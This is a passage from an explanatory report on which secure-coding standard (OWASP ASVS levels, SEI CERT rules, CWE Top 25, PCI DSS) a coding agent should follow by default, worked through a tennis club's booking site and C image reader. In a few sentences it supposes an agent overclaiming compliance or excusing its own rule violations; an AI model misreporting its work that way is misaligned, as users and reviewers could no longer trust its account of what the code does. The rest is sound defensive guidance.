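If the receipt belongs to someone else, the second query returns nothing. The site must take the number 42 from the member's session, not from the web address, where the member could change it. The treasurer, who checks payments, needs a separate rule. Under requirement 8.3.1, also at L1, the server must enforce such rules, so hiding the link to receipt 118 in the browser isn't enough.

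At L2, requirement 8.2.3 applies the same principle to individual fields. A member's record might contain a name, a phone number and whether the fee is paid. The code needs a list of the fields each kind of user can read and another of the fields they can change. Without the second list, a member who edits their own phone number could add "fee paid: yes" to the request, and the site might save it.

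L1 already has a weaker rule about fields. Under requirement 15.3.1, the site must return only the fields it needs, not the whole record. This should keep password hashes out of the member list, but it doesn't require different rules for the treasurer and an ordinary member.

At L3, requirement 8.2.4 adds controls that depend on circumstances such as the time, the user's location or the device. If someone uses the treasurer's account from an unknown phone in another country, the site might ask for a second proof of identity before showing any receipts. The code has to check this during a session as well as at sign-in. This requires recording where and on what device people usually sign in, which gives the club more personal data to protect.

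A GitHub discussion among the standard's contributors shows how they assign requirements to L3. One contributor proposed that when a component fetches data on a user's behalf, the application must check the user's own permissions, not just the component's. The contributor suggested L3 because most applications only need the check to happen somewhere, while a second check could give the most sensitive applications extra protection.

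### Decisions that someone has to write down

Each of these access rules has a matching documentation requirement. Requirement 8.1.1 (L1) calls for written rules on who can use which functions and see which data. Requirement 8.1.2 (L2) adds rules for individual fields, and 8.1.4 (L3) adds the circumstances that affect access, the risk thresholds and the response to each. OWASP's *V8*, the chapter on authorization, explains that this documentation helps people apply security decisions consistently, audit them and follow the organization's policy.

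The standard has 31 requirements in its documentation sections: four at L1, 17 at L2 and ten at L3. The four at L1 cover access, the rules for valid input, defences against password guessing and deadlines for replacing third-party components with known vulnerabilities.

Other requirements refer to the documents. For example, 7.3.1 (L2) requires the site to make inactive users sign in again "according to risk analysis and documented security decisions", but it doesn't set the number of minutes.

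The same method makes part of "insecure design" testable. Requirements 2.1.3 and 2.3.2, both at L2, call for documented limits on what users can do and for code that enforces them. The ASVS doesn't set the number of courts a member can book, but it does require a documented limit, so a reviewer can test whether the site refuses a booking that exceeds it.

All of this assumes that someone has decided. Requirement 13.1.4 (L3) even bases the schedule for changing secret keys on "the organization's threat model". Yardeni's talk gives an example of how a professional team would do it. Before writing any code to send one-time sign-in codes, the team sorts the risks into those the service must address and those the business accepts, such as a criminal taking over a user's phone number. When the tennis club makes a silent request, it hasn't accepted any risk, because nobody there has considered one.

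An agent could write the documents itself, but its code may then be checked only against its own assumptions. Suppose it writes "signed-in members can view all receipts" and builds the site that way. The written rule meets 8.1.1, and the site arguably meets 8.2.2 because the rule explicitly lets every member see every receipt. A reviewer can confirm that the code follows the document, but not that the document reflects what the club wants.

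The document is still useful. The secretary can't read the code but can read that sentence, and would probably object to it.

A generic requirement can't specify who owns which record, and sometimes even a person would be unsure. For example, it may not be obvious whether only the member who booked a court for doubles should be able to cancel it, or whether a parent should be able to see the receipt for a child's membership.

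OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* recommends a fallback of denying access by default and being able to justify each permission. For receipts, this could mean that only the uploader can see a receipt until someone names the treasurer. People notice a mistaken refusal quickly because the treasurer will complain, but hardly anyone complains about seeing too much. The fallback is less helpful for the doubles booking, where refusing three of the players is safe but may not be what the club wants.

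### L1 as the default

An advantage of the ASVS, at any level, is that it helps a buyer know what a developer promised. OWASP intends the standard for use in contracts, and CREST, which accredits security testing companies, bases one of its programmes on it. But OWASP doesn't accredit the organizations that use the standard, so the reliability of a claim like "meets ASVS L1" depends on who checked it.

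The table lists some mistakes that a coding agent could make on the club's site, with the lowest ASVS level that rules out each one.

| Mistake | Requirement | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| The search box pastes typed text into a query | 1.2.4 | L1 |
| An uploaded file's name points outside its folder | 5.3.2 | L1 |
| A member opens someone else's receipt | 8.2.2 | L1 |
| The site stores passwords as typed | 11.4.2 | L2 |
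| The source code contains the key that signs tokens | 13.3.1 | L2 |
| Uploaded text can create program objects of the attacker's choice | 1.5.2 | L2 |
| The image reader writes past the end of its memory | 1.4.1 | L2 |
| An error page shows internal details | 16.5.1 | L2 |
| Two members book the same court at once | 2.3.4 | L2 |
| Response times reveal which usernames exist | 6.3.8 | L3 |
| A huge image overloads the server | 5.2.6 | L3 |

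The case for L1 is that an agent can realistically work through its 65 requirements for a small site, and a reviewer can check most of them in the code and settings. L1 also covers some of the worst attacks. The sites behind the Lovable CVE record let strangers read other people's data, so they would have failed requirement 8.2.2.

However, a site can meet every L1 requirement while storing passwords in plain text and keeping its signing key in the source code. Andročec found both mistakes in applications built from silent requests. L1 requires the site to check each token's signature (9.1.1), but a token that an attacker signs with a stolen key passes the check. L1 also doesn't require a security log.

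OWASP kept the first level short to avoid discouraging human teams. That reason is also weaker for a coding agent, which needs hardly more work to call a password-hashing function than to store the password as typed. L1 alone is therefore too weak a default for any site with passwords.

### L2 as the default

Meeting L2 would fix the plain-text passwords, the exposed key and every other mistake in the table except the last two. Adversis' *OWASP ASVS*, an interactive guide to the standard, recommends L1 for prototypes and public blogs, and L2 for applications that handle personal information. By that guidance, the club's site needs L2 because it stores phone numbers. Yardeni argues that rigour matters even more for vibe coders, though her slides contain no evidence that an agent writes safer code when told to follow the ASVS.

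But code alone can't meet L2. Requirement 6.3.3 calls for multi-factor authentication, so members would need something like a code from their phone as well as a password to book a court. Requirement 5.4.3 calls for antivirus scans of files from untrusted sources, and 16.4.3 for sending logs to a separate system. Someone has to pay for these services and keep them running. L2 also adds 17 documentation requirements, which need decisions the club didn't know it had to make. An agent told to meet L2 might build more than the club can maintain, or claim to meet requirements that it can't.

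Some requirements combine an easy measure with a harder one. Requirement 13.3.1 bans secrets from source code, a rule an agent can always follow, but it also calls for a system such as a key vault to create, store and destroy them. A site that keeps its key in the server's settings meets the first part but probably fails the second.

It would make more sense to require L1 and add the L2 requirements that an agent can meet in code, such as password hashing, safe loading of uploaded data and keeping secrets out of source code. Yardeni says the working group designed the standard to be "forkable" and "flexible", so an adapted list fits its purpose. But whoever publishes such a default has to list the additions by number, because readers could interpret "L1 plus the easy parts of L2" differently.

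### L3 as the default

One argument for requiring L3 is that an agent doesn't get tired of long lists. Some L3 requirements would add little work for the club. For example, 14.2.8 requires the site to remove sensitive information from the metadata of uploaded files unless the user agrees to keep it. The metadata of a receipt photo can include the location where the member took it. Requirement 6.3.8 would rule out the timing flaw in the password check that Zhao and colleagues described.

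In Yardeni's demonstration, a program that was supposed to allow five guesses at a sign-in code let through 47 of 50 in a test, because several requests could read the counter before any of them had updated it. Switching to a data structure designed for simultaneous use stopped the tool that checks for such errors from reporting one, but two guesses could still read the same count. The final version adds two lines of code to lock the counter from when a request reads it until that request has saved the new value, as 15.4.2 (L3) requires.

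L3 as a whole, though, is far too demanding for a silent request. It requires a hardware-based sign-in method, such as a physical security key, and special hardware for storing secrets. It also requires full encryption of the server's memory, which the agent can't add by writing code. Few tennis clubs would use a booking site with these requirements. L3 makes sense only when someone has identified a threat that justifies it, and then the request is no longer silent.

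### Programs that aren't web applications

All three levels of the ASVS cover only web applications, web APIs (interfaces that let other programs use a site) and web services. If the secretary asked for a phone app or a program to sort photos on a laptop, much of the standard would not apply. Yardeni lists separate OWASP standards for other fields, including the MASVS for mobile apps. SoftwareMill notes that the ASVS leaves out AI systems because its creators think they deserve their own standard.

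A default of "ASVS L1" could therefore mislead someone who asks for a different kind of program, because the agent might report that it met every applicable requirement when hardly any applied.

The C program that shrinks the club's receipts falls partly within the scope because it runs as part of the site. Three L2 memory requirements cover copying data safely, checking for numbers too large for their variables, and releasing memory the program no longer needs. These are the right concerns for an image reader, but the requirements are brief. Requirement 1.4.1 requires "safer memory copy" without naming the C functions that qualify or explaining how to calculate the space an image needs. An agent could use a copying function that takes a size limit, pass it the wrong limit from the image's header, and still overwrite neighbouring memory.

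## The SEI CERT coding standards

The SEI CERT coding standards contain the kind of detail that the ASVS lacks for the image reader. CERT is the cybersecurity division of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI). Most rules have a title, a description of what the code must or mustn't do, and pairs of short examples, one that breaks the rule and one that follows it. The description is the binding part, so a program may still break the rule even if none of its code resembles the bad example.

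In a rule identifier such as INT30-C, INT stands for the chapter on integers, 30 is the rule's number and C is the language.

### A rule for the image reader

INT30-C requires programmers to ensure that calculations with unsigned integers (whole numbers that can't be negative) do not "wrap". A 32-bit unsigned integer can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. If a result is larger, the count starts again from zero and the program continues without an error.

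Suppose the club's image reader handles greyscale scans, which need one byte of memory per pixel. It reads the width and height from the file's header and reserves memory with the C function `malloc`:

```c
unsigned int width = read_width(file);
unsigned int height = read_height(file);
unsigned char *pixels = malloc(width * height);
```

An attacker uploads a receipt whose header gives a width of 65,536 and a height of 65,537. The image would need 4,295,032,832 bytes, but the multiplication wraps to 65,536, so the program reserves enough memory for only one row of pixels. When it copies in the second row, it overwrites the data that follows in memory.

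To comply with the rule, the program can test the numbers before it multiplies them:

```c
if (height == 0 || width > UINT_MAX / height) {
    return NULL;  /* reject the file */
}
unsigned char *pixels = malloc(width * height);
```

`UINT_MAX` is the largest value the integer can hold. Dividing it by 65,537 gives 65,535, so a width of 65,536 is too large and the program rejects the file. C23, the newest version of the language, also has a function that multiplies two numbers and reports whether the result fits.

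SEI's page for the rule cites real cases of the same mistake. In Mozilla's vector graphics viewer, a multiplication that wrapped could make the program reserve too little memory, and iOS 7.1 had a similar flaw.

INT30-C covers only part of the danger. A header that gives 60,000 by 60,000 pixels passes the test, and the program then tries to reserve 3.6 gigabytes, so someone still has to decide how large a receipt image the club will accept. If the header describes a small image but too much data follows, the relevant rule is ARR30-C, which prohibits using positions outside an array.

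Following INT30-C strictly can also be laborious, because a program may contain hundreds of additions and multiplications. The rule exempts some calculations, such as those that can't wrap and those where the programmer wants the number to wrap. But in a comment on the page, David Svoboda of SEI hesitated to recommend enforcing the rule because of the disruption it would cause. Another commenter later found an unchecked counter in one of SEI's own examples, though it would typically take more than 2^64 characters of input to make it wrap. Svoboda said it was an open question whether such cases matter in practice, but he rewrote the example.

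### Rules and recommendations

The CERT C standard had 121 rules and 187 recommendations as of July 2019, according to *CERT C Rules and Recommendations*, a page from MathWorks, which sells a checking tool. Recommendations are numbered from 00 to 29, and rules start at 30.

SEI sets three conditions for a rule. Breaking it must be likely to cause a defect that affects safety, reliability or security. The rule can't depend on assumptions or on special notes in the source code. And it must be possible to check whether code complies by automated analysis, mathematical proof or manual inspection. Advice that would improve a program but doesn't meet all three conditions is a recommendation.

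Svoboda explains that many recommendations fail because enforcing them would require knowing what the programmer intended. For example, FIO18-C warns that the C function `fwrite` doesn't stop at the character that normally marks the end of text. Writing past that character is a mistake if the programmer wanted to write only the text, but correct if they wanted the whole block of data.

To conform to the standard, a program has to follow its rules but not its recommendations. SEI's *Miscellaneous (MSC)* lists handling passwords carefully (MSC18-C) and avoiding weak cryptographic algorithms (MSC25-C) as recommendations. A C program that hashes passwords with an outdated algorithm could therefore conform.

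SEI grants no deviations from its rules for the sake of speed or usability. A developer who believes a violation is harmless has to convince the lead assessor, and SEI notes that fixing the code is almost always easier. This would also be a sensible policy for an agent, which could otherwise excuse its own violations.

### Languages with a CERT standard

As of April 2026, SEI listed standards for C, C++, Java, Perl and the Android platform, but still had none for JavaScript, TypeScript or Python. This is a serious gap for a default, because web browsers run JavaScript and many AI-built applications use it or TypeScript, which compiles to JavaScript. If an agent writes the club's site in TypeScript, an instruction to follow SEI CERT gives it no rules for that code. The agent could borrow some rules from the Java standard, but a reviewer might borrow different ones.

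The existing standards also differ in age. SEI wrote the Java standard mainly for Java SE 6, which came out in 2006. The C standard has a fixed 2016 edition, but SEI says its website has the most current text. SEI's list of recent changes shows edits to the C pages in December 2025. A contract can cite the 2016 edition to keep the rules from changing, but that edition predates C23 and so lacks the C23 solution for INT30-C.

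### How SEI ranks its rules

SEI gives each rule a priority, which it calculates as follows:

Priority = severity × likelihood × remediation cost

Each factor has a value from 1 to 3.

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | The program crashes or stops responding | Data change or leak | An attacker can run code |
| Likelihood of a vulnerability | Unlikely | Probable | Likely |
| Remediation cost | Tools can neither detect nor repair violations reliably | Tools can do one of the two | Tools can do both |

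The name "remediation cost" is misleading because a higher value means the repair takes less work, which raises the rule's priority. The product runs from 1 to 27. Rules that score 12 to 27 are Level 1, those from 6 to 9 are Level 2, and those from 1 to 4 are Level 3.

INT30-C and INT32-C show how much ease of repair can matter. INT32-C covers the same kind of overflow as INT30-C, but for signed integers, which can be negative. SEI's *Integers (INT)* rates violations of both rules as high in severity and likely to lead to a vulnerability. According to the page, tools can't reliably detect violations of either rule, and can repair only those of INT32-C.

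- INT30-C: 3 × 3 × 1 = 9, which is Level 2
- INT32-C: 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, which is Level 1

A tool can repair a mistake it can't reliably detect if the repair is harmless where there was no mistake. No correct C program relies on signed overflow, so a tool can add a check to every suspicious signed calculation. But unsigned integers sometimes wrap on purpose, and a check would then report an error in correct code.

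This way of measuring cost is fairly new. SEI's *Risk Assessment*, part of the Perl standard, still uses the older version, which depends on whether detection and correction are manual or automatic. It has no value for violations that tools can repair but not reliably detect. SEI's newer definition also requires that a repair change the code's behavior only for unexpected inputs.

CERT levels are easy to confuse with ASVS levels. CERT Level 1 contains the most urgent rules, while ASVS L1 is the least strict of three sets of requirements. A CERT Level 3 rule is usually one whose violation does little harm, rarely leads to an attack or is hard to fix, but someone who knows the ASVS might mistake it for an extra protection that only a bank needs. A default that requires Level 1 therefore has to name the standard. It also shouldn't treat CERT Level 1 as a top grade, because a program can reach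 it without following any Level 2 or Level 3 rules.

### What the ranking means for new code

SEI designed the ranking mainly for repairing existing programs, where a team may face more warnings than it can handle. In *Automated Code Repair for C/C++ Static Analysis Alerts*, Svoboda, Flynn and colleagues (2025) note that many static analysis warnings are false, and that finding and repairing the real defects takes a huge effort. In their experience, automatic repair can significantly reduce the number of warnings. It makes sense for a team with too many warnings to start with the serious problems that take little work to fix.

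For new code, SEI expects programmers to follow the entire CERT C standard and any recommendations that apply. SEI's *Scope* lists support for new C code as the standard's first priority and repair of old code as a close second.

When an agent builds a program from scratch, all the code is new, so by SEI's reasoning it should follow every applicable rule. A default of "CERT Level 1" would omit INT30-C, the rule that stops the image reader from reserving one row of memory for a huge picture. That rule is in Level 2 only because tools can't repair violations safely, which doesn't matter if the agent includes the check when it writes the code.

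It is simpler to leave the ranking out of the default for new code than to keep it and assume that an agent makes every repair easy. That assumption would give INT30-C a remediation cost of 3 and a score of 27, the highest possible priority. But SEI's definition requires a guarantee that the repair won't break correct code, and an agent can't give one. The ranking becomes useful again if the club later asks an agent to extend a ten-year-old C program.

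Following the whole standard is less work than the number of rules suggests. A small image reader that uses no threads or signals can ignore the chapters on them, and one that runs on Linux can ignore the chapter on Windows. But extra checks make the code longer, and a mistake in one can introduce a new bug.

Proving that code complies still takes work, even if AI can write it with little effort. SEI warns that most automatic analyses of C both miss violations and flag correct code, and the software company Vector says its checker fully supports only 51.7% of the C guidelines.

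SEI's advice on generated code only partly fits coding agents. SEI recommends validating a code-generating tool before using it and says that adherence to the standard can be one criterion, so a company could compare coding agents by how often their C code breaks the rules. SEI also distinguishes generated code that programmers never see from generated code that they maintain by hand, but in both cases it assumes that the tool works from a more abstract specification. A request in ordinary English specifies much less, and an agent may write different code each time it gets the same request, so testing the agent once can't replace checking the program it delivers.

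### CERT as a default

The strongest argument for CERT is its precision. If the image reader breaks INT30-C, a reviewer can point to the multiplication, explain which file would cause the damage and show the agent a correct version. An instruction such as "avoid insecure design" or the ASVS's "safer memory copy" is much less helpful.

The standards also have some recognition in industry. According to SEI's *Introduction*, Cisco adopted the C standard as a baseline for its products in 2011, and Oracle added all of CERT's standards to its own. SEI also has a laboratory that analyses programs and certifies those that conform, so a buyer need not rely on the developer's word alone. But certification would be excessive for one club's image reader, and the club's insurer may never have heard of CERT.

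The standards' main weakness is their omissions. SEI's chapters for C cover subjects such as arrays, memory and error handling, but not access control or deployment. The Java standard has a chapter on input validation, so it would help with the search box that pastes text into a query. But SEI excludes authentication, authorization and session management from its scope. An agent could write the whole booking site in Java, follow every rule and still show receipt 118 to the wrong member.

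SEI wrote the Java standard assuming that the program's design is already secure, and it describes conformance to the C rules as "necessary (but not sufficient)" for security. "Necessary" is a little strong, since SEI accepts in its deviation procedure that some violations are harmless.

Agents are worst at avoiding the mistakes that fall in this gap. The C standard is most detailed about memory errors, which the agents in Wu and colleagues' tests avoided far more often than information leaks. Its rules could still help, since the agents often made memory errors too, but the rules don't specify who may see which receipt.

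The C rules also don't cover whether the agent should have written the image reader in C. A language that manages memory automatically would remove most of the danger that INT30-C and ARR30-C address, and a well-maintained image library might too. If the agent chooses C, the CERT C rules are a good default for that program, but the booking site around it needs another standard.

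## Picking a standard for a given program

None of the four documents suits every program, so whoever configures a coding agent has to choose among them. They can first check whether a law, a contract or an industry scheme already sets rules for the code, and then choose the standard that best fits the kind of program and its language. If that standard leaves some mistakes uncovered, they can add a second document that covers them.

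### Rules that already apply

Suppose the tennis club lets members pay their fees by card on the site. Organisations that handle card data have to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS). Section 6.2 of version 4.0.1 (2024) covers custom software, which is software made by or for an organisation for its own use, if it runs on a system that handles card data or connects to one that does. A site that an agent writes for the club would seem to qualify.

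Requirement 6.2.4 calls for methods that prevent or mitigate common attacks on software:

- injection, such as the text that a stranger types into the search box
- attacks on data structures, including buffers and pointers
- attacks on weak cryptography
- abuse of business logic, which includes cross-site scripting
- attacks on access control
- attacks through any other vulnerability that the organisation itself ranks as high-risk

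The list covers both of the club's programs but doesn't specify how to write the code. Under requirement 6.2.1, development need only be "based on industry standards and/or best practices", which leaves the choice of standard open. Sections 6.2 and 6.3 cite two OWASP publications, one on code review and one on rating risks, but none of the four candidates.

The trade publication SC Media reports that PCI DSS 4.0 cites the OWASP Top 10 several times as a reference model. But the Top 10 would be a poor way to meet requirement 6.2.4, because none of its categories covers attacks on buffers and pointers.

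PCI DSS also has requirements that following a coding standard cannot satisfy. An assessor checks 6.2.4 by examining documented procedures and interviewing the developers. If an agent wrote the code, there may be no developer to interview, though the agent's standing instructions could arguably serve as part of the documentation. The club would also have to keep an inventory of the software's third-party components and install patches for critical vulnerabilities within a month. The ASVS requires a documented deadline for replacing vulnerable components but lets the organisation choose it.

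The council also has its own software standards, which have an advantage that none of the four candidates has. According to WithPCI's *Appendix F Leveraging the PCI Software Security Framework to Support Requirement 6*, custom software that follows one of these standards can help an organisation meet several parts of Requirement 6 without additional detailed testing.

Some customers have their own security rules, such as those the US Department of Defense publishes for applications. Under one of these rules, V-222425, a successful sign-in must not automatically give anyone access to a restricted asset (STIG Viewer, 2025). The ASVS has a similar principle, but a supplier to the department has to show that it meets the department's rule, whatever other standard it follows.

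The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets essential requirements for software and hardware products sold in the EU. Manufacturers must, for example, ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. As adopted, the act requires them to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027. It describes the results a product must achieve and doesn't prescribe any of the four candidates. A company that sells a booking app to clubs across Europe would probably have to comply, while a club that commissions a site for its own members probably wouldn't.

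The Secure Software Development Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is guidance on how organisations should develop software. It recommends that they follow secure coding practices suited to their languages, but it doesn't specify a coding standard.

Two schemes name a standard that could serve as the default. CREST's programme uses the ASVS, but only for organisations that sign up. CISA, which released the 2025 Top 25 with MITRE, advises procurement managers to use the list as a benchmark when they evaluate vendors. The list binds a supplier only if a buyer writes it into a contract.

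In most cases, the first step produces obligations but no coding standard, so the agent still has to choose one. If a contract names a standard, the agent has to follow it but can add another. For example, an agent writing a C program under a contract that mentions only the OWASP Top 10 can also apply the CERT rules.

### Rules that come with the agent

An agent may have security instructions before the user types anything. Some are in rule files, which the agent reads when it starts work. Others are in skills, packages of instructions that the agent opens when a task needs them.

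Deng and colleagues used two sets of security skills to audit AI-built applications. One was OpenAI's official security-best-practices skill, which gives guidance on finding vulnerabilities in web applications. The other was Antigravity Awesome Skills, an open-source collection with nearly 40,000 stars on GitHub, which combines static analysis tools with rules for detecting vulnerabilities. With either set, a main agent examines the program's structure and frameworks, then calls specialised agents for technologies such as React and Node.js.

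The researchers describe what both sets do and which technologies they cover, but don't name a standard behind either. The club can't tell from a label such as "best practices" whether the agent will check who owns a receipt, and a buyer has nothing to cite in a contract.

The open-source tool vsguard-mcp, which coding agents can connect to, is easier to trace to a standard because it includes a data file with the text of OWASP's *Application Security Verification Standard*, version 5.0.0. The file gives each requirement's number and level, so software can select all the L1 requirements. Anyone relying on this copy should check that it matches OWASP's current version.

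A skill or rule file gives an agent a standard to follow, but someone still has to choose that standard. Whether such files make the code safer is a separate question.

### The four standards compared

The table compares the four standards on eleven mistakes that an agent could make in the club's two programs. "Required" means an item specifically rules out the mistake, "broad" means the mistake falls only within a general category, and "absent" means no item covers it. The Top 25 ratings are based on a default that bans every weakness on the 2025 list. The SEI CERT ratings are based on the agent writing the site in Java and the image reader in C.

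| Mistake | OWASP Top 10 | CWE Top 25 | ASVS 5.0.0 | SEI CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A member opens someone else's receipt | Broad (A01) | Required (CWE-639) | Required (8.2.2, L1) | Absent |
| The search box pastes typed text into a query | Broad (A05) | Required (CWE-89) | Required (1.2.4, L1) | Required (IDS00-J) |
| Another website makes a member's browser cancel a booking | Broad (A01) | Required (CWE-352) | Required (3.5.1, L1) | Absent |
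| An uploaded file's name points outside its folder | Broad (A01) | Required (CWE-22) | Required (5.3.2, L1) | Required (FIO16-J) |
| A stranger can guess passwords without limit | Broad (A07) | Broad (CWE-284) | Required (6.3.1, L1) | Absent |
| The source code contains the key that signs tokens | Broad (A04) | Broad (CWE-284) | Required (13.3.1, L2) | Required (MSC03-J) |
| The site stores passwords as typed | Broad (A04) | Broad (CWE-200) | Required (11.4.2, L2) | Absent |
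| An error page shows internal details | Broad (A10) | Broad (CWE-200) | Required (16.5.1, L2) | Required (ERR01-J) |
| The site keeps no record of failed sign-ins | Broad (A09) | Absent | Required (16.3.1, L2) | Absent |
| Two members book the same court at once | Broad (A06) | Absent | Required (2.3.4, L2) | Absent |
| The image reader writes past the end of its memory | Absent | Required (CWE-787) | Required (1.4.1, L2) | Required (ARR30-C) |

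The third mistake is cross-site request forgery. A member signed in to the club's site visits a malicious page, which makes their browser send the club a request to cancel a booking. The browser may attach the member's session automatically, so the request looks genuine. Under requirement 3.5.1, the site must check that such requests come from its own pages, for example by including a secret token in each form.

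Some of the matches are judgement calls. In version 4.0.3 of the ASVS, OWASP itself linked the ownership check to CWE-639 and request forgery to CWE-352, but version 5.0.0 no longer has such links. The "broad" entries for the Top 25 assume that a ban on a general weakness covers the specific ones beneath it, which is a generous reading.

Of the four standards, only the ASVS has a specific requirement for every mistake in the table, partly because ten of the eleven examples chosen concern a website. Six of those requirements apply only at L2 and above. Requirement 6.3.1 leaves the limit on password guesses to the site's own documentation, so someone still has to choose it.

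The Top 10 covers ten of the mistakes, but only through broad categories. The Top 25 has specific entries for five of the mistakes, including the one in the C program, but it is weaker on missing safeguards, such as a log or a limit on guesses.

SEI CERT also rules out five, but if the agent writes the site in TypeScript instead of Java, only the rule about the image reader still applies. Storing passwords as typed isn't one of the five because SEI's Java advice to hash them (MSC62-J) is only a recommendation. SEI's Java rules on simultaneous access wouldn't prevent the double booking either, because they protect variables inside one program and the bookings are in a database.

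### Web services

For a web application or web API, the ASVS should come first. It has chapters on the three most common categories of vulnerability that Deng and colleagues found in 200 deployed AI-built web applications: broken access control, injection and authentication failures. Together these made up 60% of the 1,186 vulnerabilities. Broken access control alone accounted for 339 and affected 64% of the applications. SEI, by contrast, excludes authentication and authorization from its Java standard.

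People also seem to build web applications more than anything else with these agents. Of the 9,041 open-source applications the researchers collected, 96% were web applications and about 1% were games, the next largest group. The true share of web applications is probably lower, because the researchers collected only projects built with Claude Code or Lovable, and Lovable specialises in web applications. They also left out repositories with fewer than 500 lines of code or fewer than five files, which would exclude many short scripts.

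When a request for software gives no details, the agent will often be building a website, so the ASVS is a reasonable starting point. The agent should switch to another standard as soon as the program turns out to be something else.

The ASVS often doesn't specify how to meet a requirement, but an agent can find methods in OWASP's cheat sheets, which are short practical guides. OWASP publishes an index that links sections of the ASVS to them. For password guessing, the index links to a guide on credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other sites. The cheat sheets work well as a second document, but a reviewer should still judge the site by the numbered requirement, because a guide that offers several methods doesn't define what is enough to pass.

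### Native code

In C or C++, the programmer has to manage memory. The CERT standard for the language should come first for these programs, because its rules on memory are much more detailed than those of the ASVS.

But the CERT rules don't cover everything a native program needs. If the secretary asks for a desktop program that stores members' details on a laptop, someone has to decide how to protect the stored data and install updates safely. OWASP has a separate standard for desktop and other locally run programs, the Thick Client Application Security Verification Standard (TCASVS). OWASP says its mobile app standard can also be applied to such programs but isn't an ideal fit. An agent could use the TCASVS for the program's overall behaviour and CERT for the code.

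Rust and Go also produce native programs, but SEI has no standard for either. Reviewers can instead use the Top 25 as a list of specific mistakes to check for, though they should skip the memory errors that the language prevents.

The image reader needs rules from both the ASVS and CERT because it is a C program inside a website. The ASVS requires the site to accept only files that it can process without slowing down or failing (5.2.1, L1), and to check that certain files are the type their names suggest (5.2.2, L1). These checks don't make the C code safe, because a compressed image of a few kilobytes can have a header that gives enormous dimensions. The C program has to check those dimensions itself, even if the site has accepted the file.

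### Scripts

Suppose the secretary asks for a Python script that finds members who haven't paid and exports their names to a spreadsheet for the treasurer. The script isn't a web application, and SEI has no standard for Python, so neither the ASVS nor CERT fits well. If the script were in Perl, CERT would apply.

The Top 25 is the best starting point for most scripts because it isn't limited to one language or to the web. Several entries describe common dangers in scripts, such as running a command that contains someone else's text (CWE-78) or opening a file outside the intended folder (CWE-22). Others, such as cross-site request forgery, don't apply.

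The list still has gaps, and an agent can fill some of them with individual ASVS requirements. For example, a member could register under a name that begins with an equals sign, and the treasurer's spreadsheet might then run the name as a formula. No Top 25 entry specifically describes this mistake. ASVS requirement 1.2.10 does, and its remedy is to put a single quote in front of the name. It is an L3 requirement, but adding the quote takes very little code.

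Borrowing requirements in this way doesn't make the script compliant with the ASVS. The agent should report which requirements it used and shouldn't claim that the script meets an ASVS level.

### Infrastructure files

Infrastructure files specify how a server or cloud service runs a program. They can list the packages to install, the network connections to allow and the location of the program's secret keys. Deng and colleagues traced 135 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities to configuration. Of these, 63 were supply chain failures and 33 were cryptographic failures, 28 of them critical. A standard for these files therefore needs rules about third-party packages and secrets as well as open ports.

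None of the four candidates covers all of this in enough detail. The ASVS comes closest for a website, because it has chapters on configuration and secure communication, as well as rules about third-party components. But its requirements have to suit any hosting service, so they can't list the settings of a particular one. An agent also needs a security guide for the service it is configuring, such as the benchmarks the Center for Internet Security publishes for common operating systems and cloud platforms.

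Two rules from the PCI Security Standards Council are useful even for a club that never handles card data. Requirement 6.5.3 requires separating the test version of a system from the live one with access controls, and 6.5.6 requires removing test data and test accounts before the system goes live. An agent often creates a test account to check that sign-in works and could easily leave it on the finished site.

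### The problem of a long list

Combining standards can produce more rules than an agent can reliably follow. The club's site would have to meet up to 217 ASVS requirements at L2, and the CERT C standard had 121 rules in 2019. An agent given all 338 at once may overlook some, or spend so much effort on security that it neglects the booking system.

But shortening the list doesn't solve the problem by itself. *RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models only five general directives, drawn from OWASP standards and CWE entries. The resulting code often failed to compile and wasn't reliably safer. The five models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and the tasks involved writing single functions in existing Java projects. The result is a reason not to assume that a few general principles would work better than 338 rules, though it doesn't show how a current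 agent would handle the longer list.

It makes more sense to give the agent only the rules that matter for the code it is writing. It doesn't need the CERT C rules while it designs the booking page, or the ASVS rules on passwords while it writes the image reader. The skills in Deng and colleagues' audit already divide the work similarly, by technology. Where two standards cover the same mistake, the agent can use the more specific rule, such as ARR30-C instead of 1.4.1 for the image reader's memory.

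Dividing the rules by file can miss protections that have to be consistent across the whole program. Deng and colleagues attribute 110 vulnerabilities to agents that applied a protection in one place but not in others. In one application, the agent added a check on access keys to a new group of functions but left 11 older ones open to anyone. An agent that looks at one file at a time could easily repeat this mistake, so access rules need a separate check at the end, in which the agent lists every address on the site and confirms that each one enforces them.

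Standards can also contradict each other. Suppose the club's insurer requires members to change their passwords every three months. Requirement 6.2.10 of the ASVS (L2) prohibits such a rule and lets a password stay valid until its owner changes it or someone discovers that it is compromised. If the insurer's rule is a binding condition of the policy, the club has to follow it or negotiate a change, and the agent should record 6.2.10 as a requirement that the site deliberately doesn't meet.

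## Whether naming a standard makes agents write safer code

A standard is only worth giving to an agent if the agent then writes safer code. Researchers have tested several kinds of security instruction, from a one-line reminder to the ASVS itself. Most instructions reduced the number of security flaws, but some also made programs fail functional tests they would otherwise have passed.

### Inability and missing requirements

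An agent can leave out a protection because it doesn't know how to build it, or because it doesn't know that the program needs it. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) calls the first a capability failure and the second a specification failure.

Suppose the agent stores the tennis club's passwords without hashing them. Hashing a password takes one call to a common library, so the agent could almost certainly have done it, and probably didn't because nothing required it to. Now suppose the agent checks the size of each uploaded image but gets the calculation wrong. It already knew to check the size, so telling it to do so may not help.

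Naming a standard can supply a requirement that the prompt left out, but it can't help much if the agent is unable to write code that meets the requirement. The SEI CERT standards are a partial exception because they include examples of correct code, which an agent could imitate.

The code alone often doesn't show why an agent left out a protection. A better test is to give the agent the same task again with the requirement added. If it then builds the protection, it already had the ability. If it still fails, it may lack the ability, the requirement may have been too vague, or the agent may have overlooked it in a long list.

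Security benchmarks often don't test the same agents with and without a named standard. The agents in Wu and colleagues' tests scored low, for example, but we can't tell from those tests how well they would have done with a standard.

### A booking system built three ways

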